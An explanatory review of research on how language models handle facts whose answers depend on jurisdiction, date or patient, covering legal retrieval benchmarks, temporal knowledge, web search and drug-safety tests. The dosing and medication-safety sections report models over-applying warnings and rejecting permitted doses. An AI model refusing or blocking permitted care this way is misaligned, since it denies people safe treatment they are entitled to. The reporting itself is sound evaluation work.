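Retrieval should help with obscure local law, since the model can read the statute. Hariri and Ho (2025) tested this in *AI for Statutory Simplification* with LaborBench, a set of questions about unemployment insurance in U.S. states. A typical question is whether a given state defines "employer" differently from the federal statute. The answers come from tables that lawyers at the U.S. Department of Labor spend about six months a year updating.

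The main experiments used yes-or-no questions and five now-superseded models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. With retrieval, the model received up to five full sections of the states' statutes and regulations. Hariri and Ho scored the results by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true "yes" cases that the system finds.

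F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best combination had a precision of 0.579 and a recall of 0.857:

F1 = 2 × 0.579 × 0.857 / (0.579 + 0.857) = 0.691

The models averaged 65.6% accuracy with statute retrieval and 53.6% without it. The published averages imply that the correct answer is "yes" for about 42% of the questions, so always answering "no" would be right about 58% of the time, more often than the models were without the statutes. Always answering "yes" would give an F1 of about 0.59.

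In the 30 outputs Hariri and Ho checked by hand, the search had found the relevant provision 93% of the time. When it had, the model's answer was right only 77% of the time. In one case, a model correctly read Colorado's threshold for counting as an employer as 20 days, but read the almost identically worded federal threshold as 20 weeks.

### Errors in the official answers

A follow-up, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), tested two commercial products and a specialized research system called STARA on 1,647 of the yes-or-no questions. STARA splits a legal code into provisions and attaches to each one the definitions, cross-references and parent sections it depends on. This preserves conditions stated elsewhere in the code, which an ordinary search can easily leave out. A keyword filter then narrows the set, and a language model judges whether each remaining provision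 is relevant.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 66% | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| STARA | 83% | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| STARA, after corrections | 92% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Westlaw AI answered "yes" far too often. When asked which states can deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, it counted laws that allow deductions for child support. Its developer limits queries to 300 characters, so Afane and colleagues had to remove much of the context that defined each question. Lexis+ AI, by contrast, missed most of the provisions it should have found.

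The last row of the table is there because the official answers were incomplete. STARA answered "yes" 181 times when the Department of Labor's tables implied "no". Afane and colleagues checked each case against the statutes and found that STARA was right in 135. For example, the department's tables left out programmes in Maryland and Vermont that let unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business.

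STARA's 92% is not comparable with the other systems' scores, because Afane and colleagues corrected the tables' answers only where STARA had disagreed with them. In a check of three questions, 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false positives and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 were also due to errors in the tables. STARA's 83% is the fairer figure to compare, and it is still well ahead of the rest. Some of the researchers had helped to develop STARA.

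The omissions also cast doubt on LaborBench's comparison of states. With retrieval, Hariri and Ho's average F1 ranged from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas. The follow-up found nine omissions for Michigan and one for Arkansas, so some of the apparent differences in how well models handle each state's law may reflect how completely the department recorded it.

Many of STARA's remaining false positives came from rules that had expired but were still in the legal code. For example, it reported that Michigan calculates benefits from weekly wages, quoting a provision that covers only benefit years beginning before October 2000. The question didn't specify whether expired rules count. In two other cases, STARA cited a provision from the wrong state.

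### One Act, two definitions

Each American state has its own code, so a search can at least be restricted to the right one. In the United Kingdom a single Act of Parliament can set different rules for England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. Kanwal, Robaldo and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Jurisdictional Variations?*, give the example of section 47 of the Education Act 2005, which defines "denominational education" twice:

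- In England, it is religious education that the Education Act 2002 requires but that does not follow an agreed syllabus.
- In Wales, it is teaching related to "Religion, Values and Ethics" under a Welsh Act of 2021 and the relevant trust deed.

The question of what the term means "under the Education Act 2005" names the country, the statute and the year, but it still has two answers. A model given the whole section also receives an incorrect definition next to the correct one and could use it by mistake.

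Not every mention of a territory marks a difference of this kind. Section 114 of the same Act defines "regulations" as those made by the Secretary of State in relation to England and by the Assembly in relation to Wales. Although different bodies make the regulations, their content may be identical.

Kanwal and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an older model, to sort 245 sections of six Acts by whether the law really differs between territories or the section merely mentions one. They checked 80 of the sections by hand and found one in the wrong category. Omissions were a bigger problem. When given 35 sections of the Housing and Regeneration Act 2008, the model covered only 20 on its first run and 32 on its second. It typically left out sections that imply their territory through a cross-reference or a procedural detail. The test included only sections that mention a territory, so it doesn't show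 how a model would handle a section whose territorial limit is stated elsewhere in the Act.

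## Questions whose answer depends on the date

STARA, the legal search system, often went wrong by citing rules from the right state that had already expired. A date can matter to a question in three ways, and California's minimum wage provides an example of each:

- The question names a date. "What was the minimum wage on 31 December 2015?" has the answer $9.00.
- The question means "now". "What is the minimum wage?" has the answer $16.90 in December 2026 and $17.40 from 1 January 2027.
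- The question asks about a period with a start and an end. "What was the minimum wage in 2014?" has two answers, because the rate was $8.00 until 30 June and $9.00 from 1 July.

As the 2014 example shows, naming a year doesn't always leave a single answer. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, have exact terms for this. A fact's validity period, [a, b], runs from the date it becomes true to the date it stops being true. For the $9.00 rate, that is 1 July 2014 to 31 December 2015. If t is the day, month or year in the question, then t is:

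- correct for the fact if it lies entirely within the period (t ⊆ [a, b]), as 2015 does
- incorrect if it lies entirely outside (t ∩ [a, b] = ∅), as 2016 does
- transitional if it overlaps the period only in part, as 2014 does.

The best reply about a transitional year gives both answers and the date of the change.

### Why training text contains conflicting answers

A 2015 page that gives California's minimum wage as $9.00 and a 2016 page that gives it as $10.00 may both still be online a decade later. Both were right when written, but many such sentences carry no date, so a model learning to predict the next word is trained on several different endings to almost the same sentence. Older answers also tend to appear more often, because people have had longer to write about a former prime minister than about one who took office last month.

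*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in OLMo 2, a family of small models with public training data. The data ran to 2023, but in the main body of text, 2008 was the year that most often followed the word "In". The models were also asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. Before instruction tuning, they gave a real but outdated answer to 81% of the prompts and the current answer to only 4%. Larger models probably do better, but their training text contains the same kind of conflict.

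### Recall when the question names a date

If the question names a date, a model can in principle select the right answer from the conflicting ones. SituatedQA's early systems gained little from an added date. To test newer models, Ammar Khodja and colleagues built TimeStress from 2,003 well-known facts in Wikidata, a public database. Each fact had a single validity period of more than three years, which ended before 2021. The researchers wrote each fact as a question followed by its answer, and put different dates in front:

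- "In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama"
- "In 1998, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama"

A model wins the comparison if it gives the answer a higher probability after the correct date than after the incorrect one:

Pr(answer | question, correct date) > Pr(answer | question, incorrect date)

The win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins, and guessing would score 50%. The study covered 18 models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and OpenELM families, all since superseded. The best five had win rates of 72 to 83%, depending on the model and on whether the dates were years, months or days.

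Ammar Khodja and colleagues put more weight on a stricter score, the share of facts for which a model wins every comparison. The best model did so for 6% of the facts, and most of the other models for no more than 2%. These figures sound worse than they are because each fact involves hundreds of comparisons, and a model that wins 99% of them still fails on that fact.

Each comparison also tests the same answer under two dates, whereas answering an ordinary question means choosing between answers for one date. A model that gives "Barack Obama" a probability of 10% for 2011 and 1% for 1998 wins the comparison, even if it would have named somebody else for both years. A model could also lose a comparison without ever naming the wrong president. TimeStress is therefore better evidence of how strongly a model associates a fact with its dates than of how often it would give a user the wrong answer.

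### Near the edges of a validity period

To see where the errors fall, Ammar Khodja and colleagues measured how far each date is from the middle of the validity period, as a multiple of the period's length:

distance = (days between the midpoint of the date and the midpoint of the period) / (days in the period)

Obama's presidency lasted eight years and its midpoint was in January 2013. The middle of 1998 is about 14.5 years earlier, so its distance is 14.5 / 8 ≈ 1.8. Any date inside the period has a distance below 0.5.

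On average, the models gave an answer its highest probabilities for years in the period when it was correct, and the probability fell gradually with distance from that period. It was much higher for transitional years, when a fact begins or ends, than for years when the answer was incorrect. Ammar Khodja and colleagues suggest that this is because people write most about a fact in its transitional years, such as when a president takes or leaves office.

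The researchers then looked at facts that a model seemed to know well, with a win rate of at least 95%. Most errors on these facts were near misses, like placing Obama in the White House in 2007. Of the incorrect years that still beat a correct one, 72% had a distance between 0.5 and 1, although that band contains only about a ninth of the incorrect dates in the test. The other 28% had a distance of 1 or more, and 9% of the total had a distance of 3 or more. For Obama, a distance of 3 would mean a year such as 1988. Ammar Khodja and colleagues stress these distant errors, which a person who knew the dates would not make.

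Adding a month or day to the year should make no difference, since a fact that was true throughout 2011 was also true in May 2011. Yet when one of the five most robust models got every comparison right for a fact at one level of date detail, it got at least one wrong at another level an average of 38% of the time. This average covers moves from years to days and from days to years. Presenting the statements as a chat reduced the failures to 32%, mostly by helping with moves from coarse dates to finer ones. Because a single wrong comparison counts as a failure, these rates don't mean that adding a day would change a third of a model's answers.

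### Temporal heads

Some researchers have looked inside models for the parts that connect a date to a fact. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, searched for heads that matter only when the answer depends on a year. They studied three small models that are now several generations old, and proceeded in three steps:

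1. Give the model a prompt such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was", and switch off its internal connections to see how much each one contributes. A connection's importance is log p(correct answer, full model) − log p(correct answer, connection off). The most important ones form a "circuit" for that fact.
2. Compare the circuits for dated facts with those for facts that don't change, such as the colour of the inside of a fruit. Heads that appear in nearly all of the first group and none of the second are "temporal heads". Llama 2 had two, and each of the other models had one.
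3. Switch off only the temporal heads and test the model again.

The results below are the average probability of the correct answer, in percent, for the first two kinds of fact, and F1 scores for trivia.

| Model | Dated facts | Unchanging facts | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3 mini | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

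Without its temporal heads, Llama 2 often chose a president from another year. The heads also contributed, though less strongly, when the prompt described the year instead of stating it, as in "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". This suggests they respond to time and not just to digits.

The experiment is good evidence that these heads help the models recall dated facts, since switching them off selectively damaged that recall. It doesn't show that the heads store dated knowledge. The models kept about 73 to 88% of their original score on dated facts, so most of their recall doesn't depend on these heads. Park and colleagues also found "backup" heads that appeared in the circuits for some facts and years but not others. The circuits came from only eight subjects, including David Beckham's teams and Chrysler's chief executives, in three years. The main method doesn't work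 on models with a newer attention design, such as Llama 3, although a rougher check found similar heads there.

### Which year a model takes as current

A question about the present requires the model to have some idea of the current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured this in two ways. In the one that doesn't involve asking the model for the year, they gave models the words "In 1960 there", "In 2030 there" and so on, and compared the probabilities of past verbs ("was", "were") with those of present and future ones ("is", "are", "will"). They took the implied current year to be the first one for which the past verbs were less likely than the others.

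Across 13 models without instruction tuning, the implied year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had data up to December 2023 but an implied year of 2022.

For the other measure, the researchers used ten prompts that call for the year outright, such as a story that begins "The year is". OLMo 2's initial training has two stages, first on general web text and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, and the two measures gave very different results:

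| Model and stage | Year implied by verbs | Year stated (average ± spread over prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, after web text | 2021 | 2015 ± 2.3 |
| 1B, after chosen text | 2023 | 2011 ± 15.0 |
| 7B, after web text | 2022 | 2016 ± 3.7 |
| 7B, after chosen text | 2024 | 2016 ± 3.8 |

After instruction tuning, both models stated 2023 in response to every prompt, and the year implied by their verbs stayed about the same. To test whether they stated 2023 because it was the most common year in the tuning data, van Adrichem and colleagues tuned the smaller model again on altered data. When they moved every year forward by 200, the model gave the current year as 2223. When they removed all examples that contained years, it consistently gave 2021. Tuning therefore seems to teach a model to give one consistent answer, which largely depends on the years in the tuning examples.

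Many chatbots receive today's date in their system prompt, but a model that can state the date may still choose verbs that don't fit it. In one test, the smaller model was told that the current year was 1900, then 1901, and so on through 2250. A version whose tuning had included such statements gave the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verbs matched that year in only 1.7% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B did best of the other models tested. It always gave the right year, but its verbs matched only 53% of the time. Prompting, retraining on shifted years and directly editing the model's weights each failed to reliably change both the stated year and the verbs.

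It isn't clear how much this matters for factual questions. Completing "In 2025 there" with "will" is a grammatical habit, which is only weak evidence of which prime minister the model would name. Even if a model consistently treats the current date as December 2026, the date indicates only that its knowledge is old, not what has changed.

### Changed facts and web search

A model with web access can look up what has changed, but only if it searches. In January 2026, *Wired* asked several chatbots about the United States' capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. One replied, "That didn't happen," according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article in the journalism magazine CJR.

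A model's confidence is a poor guide to when it should search, since confidence may be high for an answer that has become outdated since training ended. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) labelled 3,511 questions by whether the answer had changed since each model's training, then trained a simple classifier to predict this from the model's internal activity. The signal the classifier used was separate from the model's correctness and uncertainty. Training data can't include changes that came later, so the signal presumably reflects which kinds of fact tend to change. That could still help decide when to search.

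Search helps a great deal with simple questions. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, including footballers' clubs, company figures and drug labels. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, correctly answered 23.3% of a set of open questions without search. With its own web search, it correctly answered 93.5% of the questions it attempted.

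The remaining errors often came from reading too little. On 8 August 2026, Luna had to check the claim that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and confirmed the claim, citing PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March. In 53.6% of the cases where it searched, Luna read only the short previews in the search results before answering.

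Walters and colleagues also gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same saved search results. Answers based only on previews were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. This doesn't prove that opening pages prevents errors, since a model may behave differently on harder questions. A more direct test put the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt. Gemma 4 31B accepted the outdated version of 14 of 50 claims about sport when it had to find the page itself, and of none when the page was provided. Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model, still accepted 8 of 49 with the page provided.

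The 93.5% figure may be higher than it would be in everyday use. Most prompts required the model to end with a line in a fixed format, where it could say that it was unable to verify the claim. In a separate check, this format reduced Luna's acceptance of false claims by 17.5 percentage points.

Questions that need several steps of research are much harder. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, took 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three existing datasets. In the hardest, SealQA, experts had revised each question until leading models consistently failed it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four models that have since been superseded:

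| Model | All questions, no search | All questions, search | Easiest set, search | SealQA, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 70.1 | 85.7 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0 | 64.6 | 75.5 | 56.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0 | 51.4 | 75.5 | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4 | 49.3 | 79.6 | 32.8 |

When GPT-5.4 and Gemini failed, their searches had usually found the necessary information, but conflicting pages misled them. Some apparent failures came from errors in the answer key. Hu and colleagues traced 86% of the key's errors to changes since it was written, mostly because the answer was no longer true. A benchmark about the present needs constant maintenance, or it will count current answers as wrong.

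### When a law starts and stops applying

In law, the end of a validity period is often hard to find, because a later act can replace part of an earlier one and leave the rest in force. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested this with LEGAL-LINK-EU, a set of 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of European Union acts from 1953 to 2025. In each pair, one act affects the other in one of seven ways:

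- it repeals the other act, either explicitly or by implication
- it makes the other act obsolete
- it extends the other act's validity or its application
- it completes or corrects the other act.

One question is which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983, just after a new regulation had come into force. The new regulation applied to saithe, but an earlier one still governed herring. A model that chose the newest regulation for both would be wrong about herring.

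Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Without the documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70.5% and GPT-OSS 120B scored 62.6%. With both documents, they scored 97.5% and 92.5%. These are older models, and the scores without documents may overstate their knowledge, because models can evidently rule out some wrong options without the question. On other multiple-choice law tests, Gemini averaged 65% when given only the options.

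Molfetta and colleagues' results give little support to their claim that implied repeals are especially difficult. Llama 3.1 8B, when given the documents, scored 62.1% on both implied and explicit repeals. GPT-OSS 120B did slightly better on implied repeals (92.5%) than on explicit ones (88.8%).

The researchers also used software to rewrite the documents so that a wrong option looked right, for example by changing an effective date or widening a regulation's scope. Gemini's score fell to 14.0% and GPT-OSS 120B's to 13.4%, while the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.8%. Molfetta and colleagues call this sycophancy towards citations and conclude that larger models are more prone to it. The prompt warned that details might be misleading, but the models had no other copy of the regulation to compare, so one that read the altered text accurately would reach the altered answer. The low scores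 therefore reflect careful reading as much as misplaced trust, and a lawyer given a forged regulation might well make the same mistake.

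## Medicines: approval status, contraindications and dose

The right answer to a question about a medicine depends on the country and the date, as it does in law, and also on the patient. A drug and a disease can be related in three main ways:

- An indication is a disease that a regulator has approved the drug to treat.
- An off-label use is a disease that doctors treat with the drug without that approval.
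- A contraindication is a condition in which the drug is too dangerous to take.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic, for a range of infections, including infectious diarrhoea. Doctors also use it to treat chancroid, a sexually transmitted infection. The US public health agency recommends this use, but the FDA has not approved it. People with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, should avoid ciprofloxacin whatever infection they have, because it can make the weakness worse.

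"Ciprofloxacin treats chancroid" is true of medical practice but false if it means that the FDA has approved the drug for that use, and it would be dangerous advice for someone with myasthenia gravis.

### How often reference texts mention a drug's limits

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, investigated whether people write less about who must avoid a drug than about what it treats, and whether models know less about it as a result. They took their facts from PrimeKG, a database that links drugs to diseases, and chose 574 drugs with at least three indications and three contraindications. For each drug they drew three of each at random, which gave 1,722 facts of each kind. They then looked for the name of each disease in three sources:

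- the drug's English Wikipedia article
- 40 abstracts from PubMed, an index of medical research (20 from a search about treatment and 20 from a search about harm)
- the drug's FDA label, the official document for prescribers, which they found for 472 of the drugs.

| Source | Indications mentioned | Contraindications mentioned | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
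| Wikipedia and PubMed together | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |
| Whole FDA label | 23.7% | 22.9% | 1.05 |

The odds of a mention are the share of facts that the text mentions divided by the share it leaves out. For Wikipedia and PubMed together, that is 29.0 / 71.0 = 0.41 for indications and 15.9 / 84.1 = 0.19 for contraindications, a ratio of about 2.2. The published ratio, 2.19, comes from comparing each drug only with itself, so that famous drugs with long articles can't distort the result. For drug d, let a and b be the numbers of indications that the text mentions and omits, c and e the same numbers for contraindications, and n their total:

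OR = Σ (a_d × e_d / n_d) / Σ (b_d × c_d / n_d)

If the text mentions two of a drug's three indications and one of its three contraindications, that drug adds 2 × 2 / 6 to the top of the fraction and 1 × 1 / 6 to the bottom. A drug with no mentions adds nothing to either. A result of 2.19 means that the odds of a mention are about twice as high for a benefit as for a limit of the same drug. The shares mentioned differ by a factor of 1.8.

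PrimeKG has about three times as many contraindications as indications, so a short article might omit some for lack of space. When Rayeed and colleagues adjusted for the number of facts per drug, contraindications were still less likely than indications to appear in Wikipedia and PubMed. But the gap in Wikipedia was large only for drugs with few facts. It was 13.9 percentage points for drugs with three to five facts of a given type and 1.6 points for those with 13 or more.

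The FDA label's coverage is even only under a broad definition of a contraindication. Four annotators read a sample of the sentences that mentioned a disease from the contraindication list. They classed more than 80% as warnings and 10 to 11% as prohibitions. The label of the painkiller ketorolac, for example, warns that drugs of its type raise the risk of a heart attack. This warning describes a possible harm to anyone who takes the drug, whereas a prohibition such as "do not give this to people who have had a heart attack" limits who may take it. When the researchers counted only prohibitions, the whole label stated 2.2% of the contraindications, compared with 18.9% of the indications.

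Even this does not measure how much the labels leave out, because PrimeKG's entries are often narrower than the official wording. For example, ciprofloxacin's label has a prominent warning about myasthenia gravis, but the study counts the fact as missing because PrimeKG lists "adult-onset myasthenia gravis".

### What small models recall about benefits and limits

Rayeed and colleagues then tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of small open models from 2024, on 600 facts of each kind. Each closed-book question offered five diseases, so guessing would score 20%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with model size in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

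| Model size | Indications | Off-label uses | Contraindications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31.5 | 28.5 | 22.2 |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 35.8 | 25.3 |
| 3 | 45.3 | 32.7 | 24.2 |
| 7 | 50.8 | 35.0 | 23.8 |
| 14 | 49.8 | 35.8 | 27.2 |

The largest model was more accurate than the smallest by 18.3 points on indications, 7.3 on off-label uses and 5.0 on contraindications. Wikipedia also covers indications most (16.8%), followed by off-label uses (10.5%) and contraindications (6.7%).

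The off-label questions asked which disease the drug is "sometimes used off-label to treat", so the approval status was already in the question. They show how well a model recognizes such uses, but not whether it would tell a patient that the regulator hasn't approved them.

### Does missing text explain the errors?

Rayeed and colleagues attribute the models' failures to safety facts missing from ordinary text, though they acknowledge that they found only a correlation, since they could not inspect the training data. Some of their results support this explanation. Between the smallest and largest models, accuracy rose by 17.5 points on contraindications that Wikipedia mentions and by 4.1 points on the rest.

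But missing text can't be the whole explanation. Even among facts that Wikipedia mentions, the largest model got 84.2% of indications right and only 40.0% of contraindications. The second figure is imprecise because it is based on only 40 contraindications, but the difference is very large. The researchers suggest this may be because articles state a drug's uses at the start and put its warnings in long lists.

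Giving models a passage to read didn't close the gap between contraindications and indications either. In a harder test, the wrong options were mostly diseases closely related to the right one, and models could also choose "Not enough information to tell". When three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters received a passage that mentioned the right disease, they averaged about 46% on contraindications and 88% on indications. The passage raised their accuracy by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 on indications. Rayeed and colleagues conclude that models use written safety facts just as well as written benefits, which is true of the improvement but not of the final scores.

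With such a passage, the models chose "Not enough information" for 42% of contraindication questions and only 6% of indication questions. This remaining gap may be due as much to the questions as to the models. If the passage merely warned that the drug could cause a disease, it was reasonable not to conclude that people with that disease must never take it.

Other questions required distinctions that make no difference to a patient. When asked who must not take ciprofloxacin, Qwen2.5 7B chose "myasthenia gravis with thymus hyperplasia" and was marked wrong because the expected answer was "adult-onset myasthenia gravis". The official warning covers myasthenia gravis in general.

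### Consulting the official label

Since FDA labels mention more of the limits, Rayeed and colleagues gave the models a passage from the label instead of one from Wikipedia and PubMed. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 55.8% on the 135 contraindication questions where the label mentioned the right disease, but on the other 211, it fell by 4.9 points. Using labels for contraindications and ordinary text for indications improved accuracy over the whole test by only 1.5 points, which could be chance.

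The 15.8-point gain also depends on a nearly perfect search, because the researchers selected each passage around mentions of the right answer. A real system has to find the relevant part of the label without knowing the answer. Searching only the "Contraindications" section isn't enough, because it mentioned just 2.6% of PrimeKG's contraindications. Most of the safety information was in warnings elsewhere in the document.

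A search can also return the label of a different product. A search for tretinoin, a skin treatment, returned the label of a gel that also contains the antibiotic clindamycin. The label's warning about bowel disease is there because of the clindamycin, so a model could wrongly apply it to someone using tretinoin alone.

Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *FDARxBench*, tested how well models read labels. With advice from FDA staff who assess generic drugs, they used a language model to write and filter 17,223 questions about 700 labels. Most questions need one section of the label and some need two. For another 3,935, the label has no answer and the model should abstain. The ten models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded. Their average accuracy on the answerable questions was as follows:

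| What the model received | One-section questions | Two-section questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 22% | 34% |
| The whole label | 53% | 40% |
| Only the relevant passages | 79% | 74% |

Models did much better with only the relevant passages than with the whole label, and their accuracy was lower for longer labels. Given the whole label, they wrongly said it didn't answer 17% of one-section questions and 28% of two-section ones. GPT-5.2 did slightly better on two-section questions without the label (45%) than with it (42%).

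The true accuracy may be higher, because the model that graded the answers rejected some that people accepted. In a check of 19 answers to one-section questions, this happened four times, and its verdicts matched the human ones on the other 15.

The correct answer to many dose questions in *FDARxBench* depends on a qualifier. One asks for the starting dose of Wakix, a narcolepsy drug, in adults. The answer is 8.9 mg once a day, half the maximum of 17.8 mg that an adult can reach after a week. In an example from the grading instructions, patients taking saxagliptin, a diabetes drug, should take 2.5 mg a day if their eGFR (a measure of kidney function) is below 45. An answer of "5 mg regardless of kidney function" fails, and so can one that omits a major limit on which patients a dose is for. Xiong and colleagues don't report a separate score for dose questions, so their results don't show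 whether models do worse on these than on other questions.

### When a patient's details change

A model can know a safety rule and still apply it to the wrong people. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 467 questions based on official safety guidance. The sources include the Beers Criteria, which list drugs older adults should generally avoid, and similar guidance for children and pregnant women.

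In 284 questions the patient's details are fixed. The other 183 come from sets in which a detail such as age, pregnancy or kidney function changes but the drugs to choose from stay the same. For example, if a rule warns against a drug for people aged 65 and over, that drug is the answer when the question asks which one a 75-year-old should avoid. If the patient is 45, the answer may be "None of the above". Models received each version separately, with no indication that another existed.

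Accuracy averaged 63.6% on the fixed cases and 45.1% on the changed ones, and every model did worse on the changed ones. The table gives percentages for some of the models and the average for all 28. "Both versions" is the share of linked pairs in which the model answered both questions correctly.

| Model | Fixed cases | Rule applies after the change | Rule no longer applies | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
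| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7 | 74.6 | 77.9 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 61.8 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.3 | 67.6 | 50.0 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.2 | 63.4 | 42.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6 | 62.0 | 35.3 | 21.3 |
| Average of 28 models | 63.6 | 57.7 | 37.1 | 20.0 |

Most models were much more accurate when a warning applied than when it didn't. Hou and colleagues found that models often mentioned the changed detail in their explanations but still repeated the original warning. This is a form of overgeneralization, since it applies a rule for older adults to everyone. It is usually less dangerous than missing a contraindication, but it can deny a patient a safe treatment.

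The question format may exaggerate the problem. Models had to select exactly the right set of options, and some may tend to avoid "None of the above" whatever the subject. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better when the rule no longer applied than when it did, so the format doesn't make this error inevitable.

Medical training didn't reliably help. The 12 medically trained models averaged 38.3% on the changed cases, compared with 45.5% for the nine general open models, although this comparison mixes models of different sizes and families. In a closer comparison, MedGemma 27B scored 51.4%, while Gemma 3, the general model of the same size from the same developer, scored 33.3%.

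### Is it safe to take another dose?

Even for a familiar painkiller, the maximum dose depends on the product and on what the person has already taken. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, tested eight models on 230 questions from adults about paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) and ibuprofen. Most of the questions came from Reddit. Two annotators labelled each one "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", based on the limits on American packaging:

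| Product | Single dose | Time between doses | Limit in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol Regular Strength (325 mg paracetamol) | 650 mg | 4–6 hours | 3,250 mg |
| Tylenol Extra Strength (500 mg paracetamol) | 1,000 mg | 6 hours | 3,000 mg |
| Advil (200 mg ibuprofen) | 200 mg, or 400 mg if that doesn't work | 4–6 hours | 1,200 mg |

The stronger Tylenol tablets have a lower daily limit than the weaker ones, and both limits are below the general maximum of 4,000 mg for paracetamol. A model that uses only the general maximum can therefore approve a dose above the limit on the packet. GPT-4o mini, an old model, approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because the total came to 4,000 mg. It did not apply the limit of 1,000 mg for a single dose.

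If someone asks whether they can take another 500 mg because the first 500 mg didn't work, the answer depends on when they took it. The correct label is "ambiguous", and a chatbot should ask for the time. The table compares four of the models, in percent:

| Model | Correct overall | Forbidden doses approved | Missing information recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 54.8 | 14.9 | 78.6 |
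| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.2 | 22.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.3 | 48.2 | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.8 | 60.5 | 7.1 |

GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-4o mini had almost the same overall accuracy, but the older model approved forbidden doses more than three times as often. Terra lost many of its points through caution. It recognized only about half of the permitted doses, and it mostly treated the forbidden doses that it failed to reject as ambiguous instead of approving them. For a person deciding whether to take more tablets, that is a much better mistake. (Always answering "no" would have scored 49.6%, so overall accuracy is a poor guide here.)

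Kousar and colleagues also tried giving models two kinds of help. A reminder to check the strength, timing and earlier doses, and to look for missing information, made models more cautious but sometimes less accurate. A sheet with the official limits improved accuracy, but it could lead models to apply the limits without noticing that information was missing.

The answer key also has a default scope. Some questions use the British name "paracetamol", and the limit on British packs of 500 mg tablets is 4,000 mg in 24 hours, so a "yes" that is wrong under the Extra Strength limit could be right for someone in Britain. The test also excludes children, whose doses often depend on weight.

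### When one regulator has no rule

A company that wants to sell a drug in both the United States and the European Union has to satisfy the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RegDivergence-101*, tested whether software can tell how the two agencies' requirements compare. Each of their 101 items pairs statements about the same topic, with one of three labels:

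- agree (42 pairs): both agencies require essentially the same thing
- diverge (38 pairs): the requirements conflict
- silent (21 pairs): one agency regulates something that the other doesn't address.

In one of the diverging pairs, the FDA recommends following gene-therapy patients for 15 years, while the EMA leaves the period to a case-by-case assessment of risk. The pairs cover how companies should develop and test drugs, not which drugs the agencies have approved.

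The researchers compared the F1 scores of four methods:

| Method | Agree | Diverge | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap and hand-written rules | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Small entailment model | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with each rule first reduced to a structured summary | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with the full statements | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

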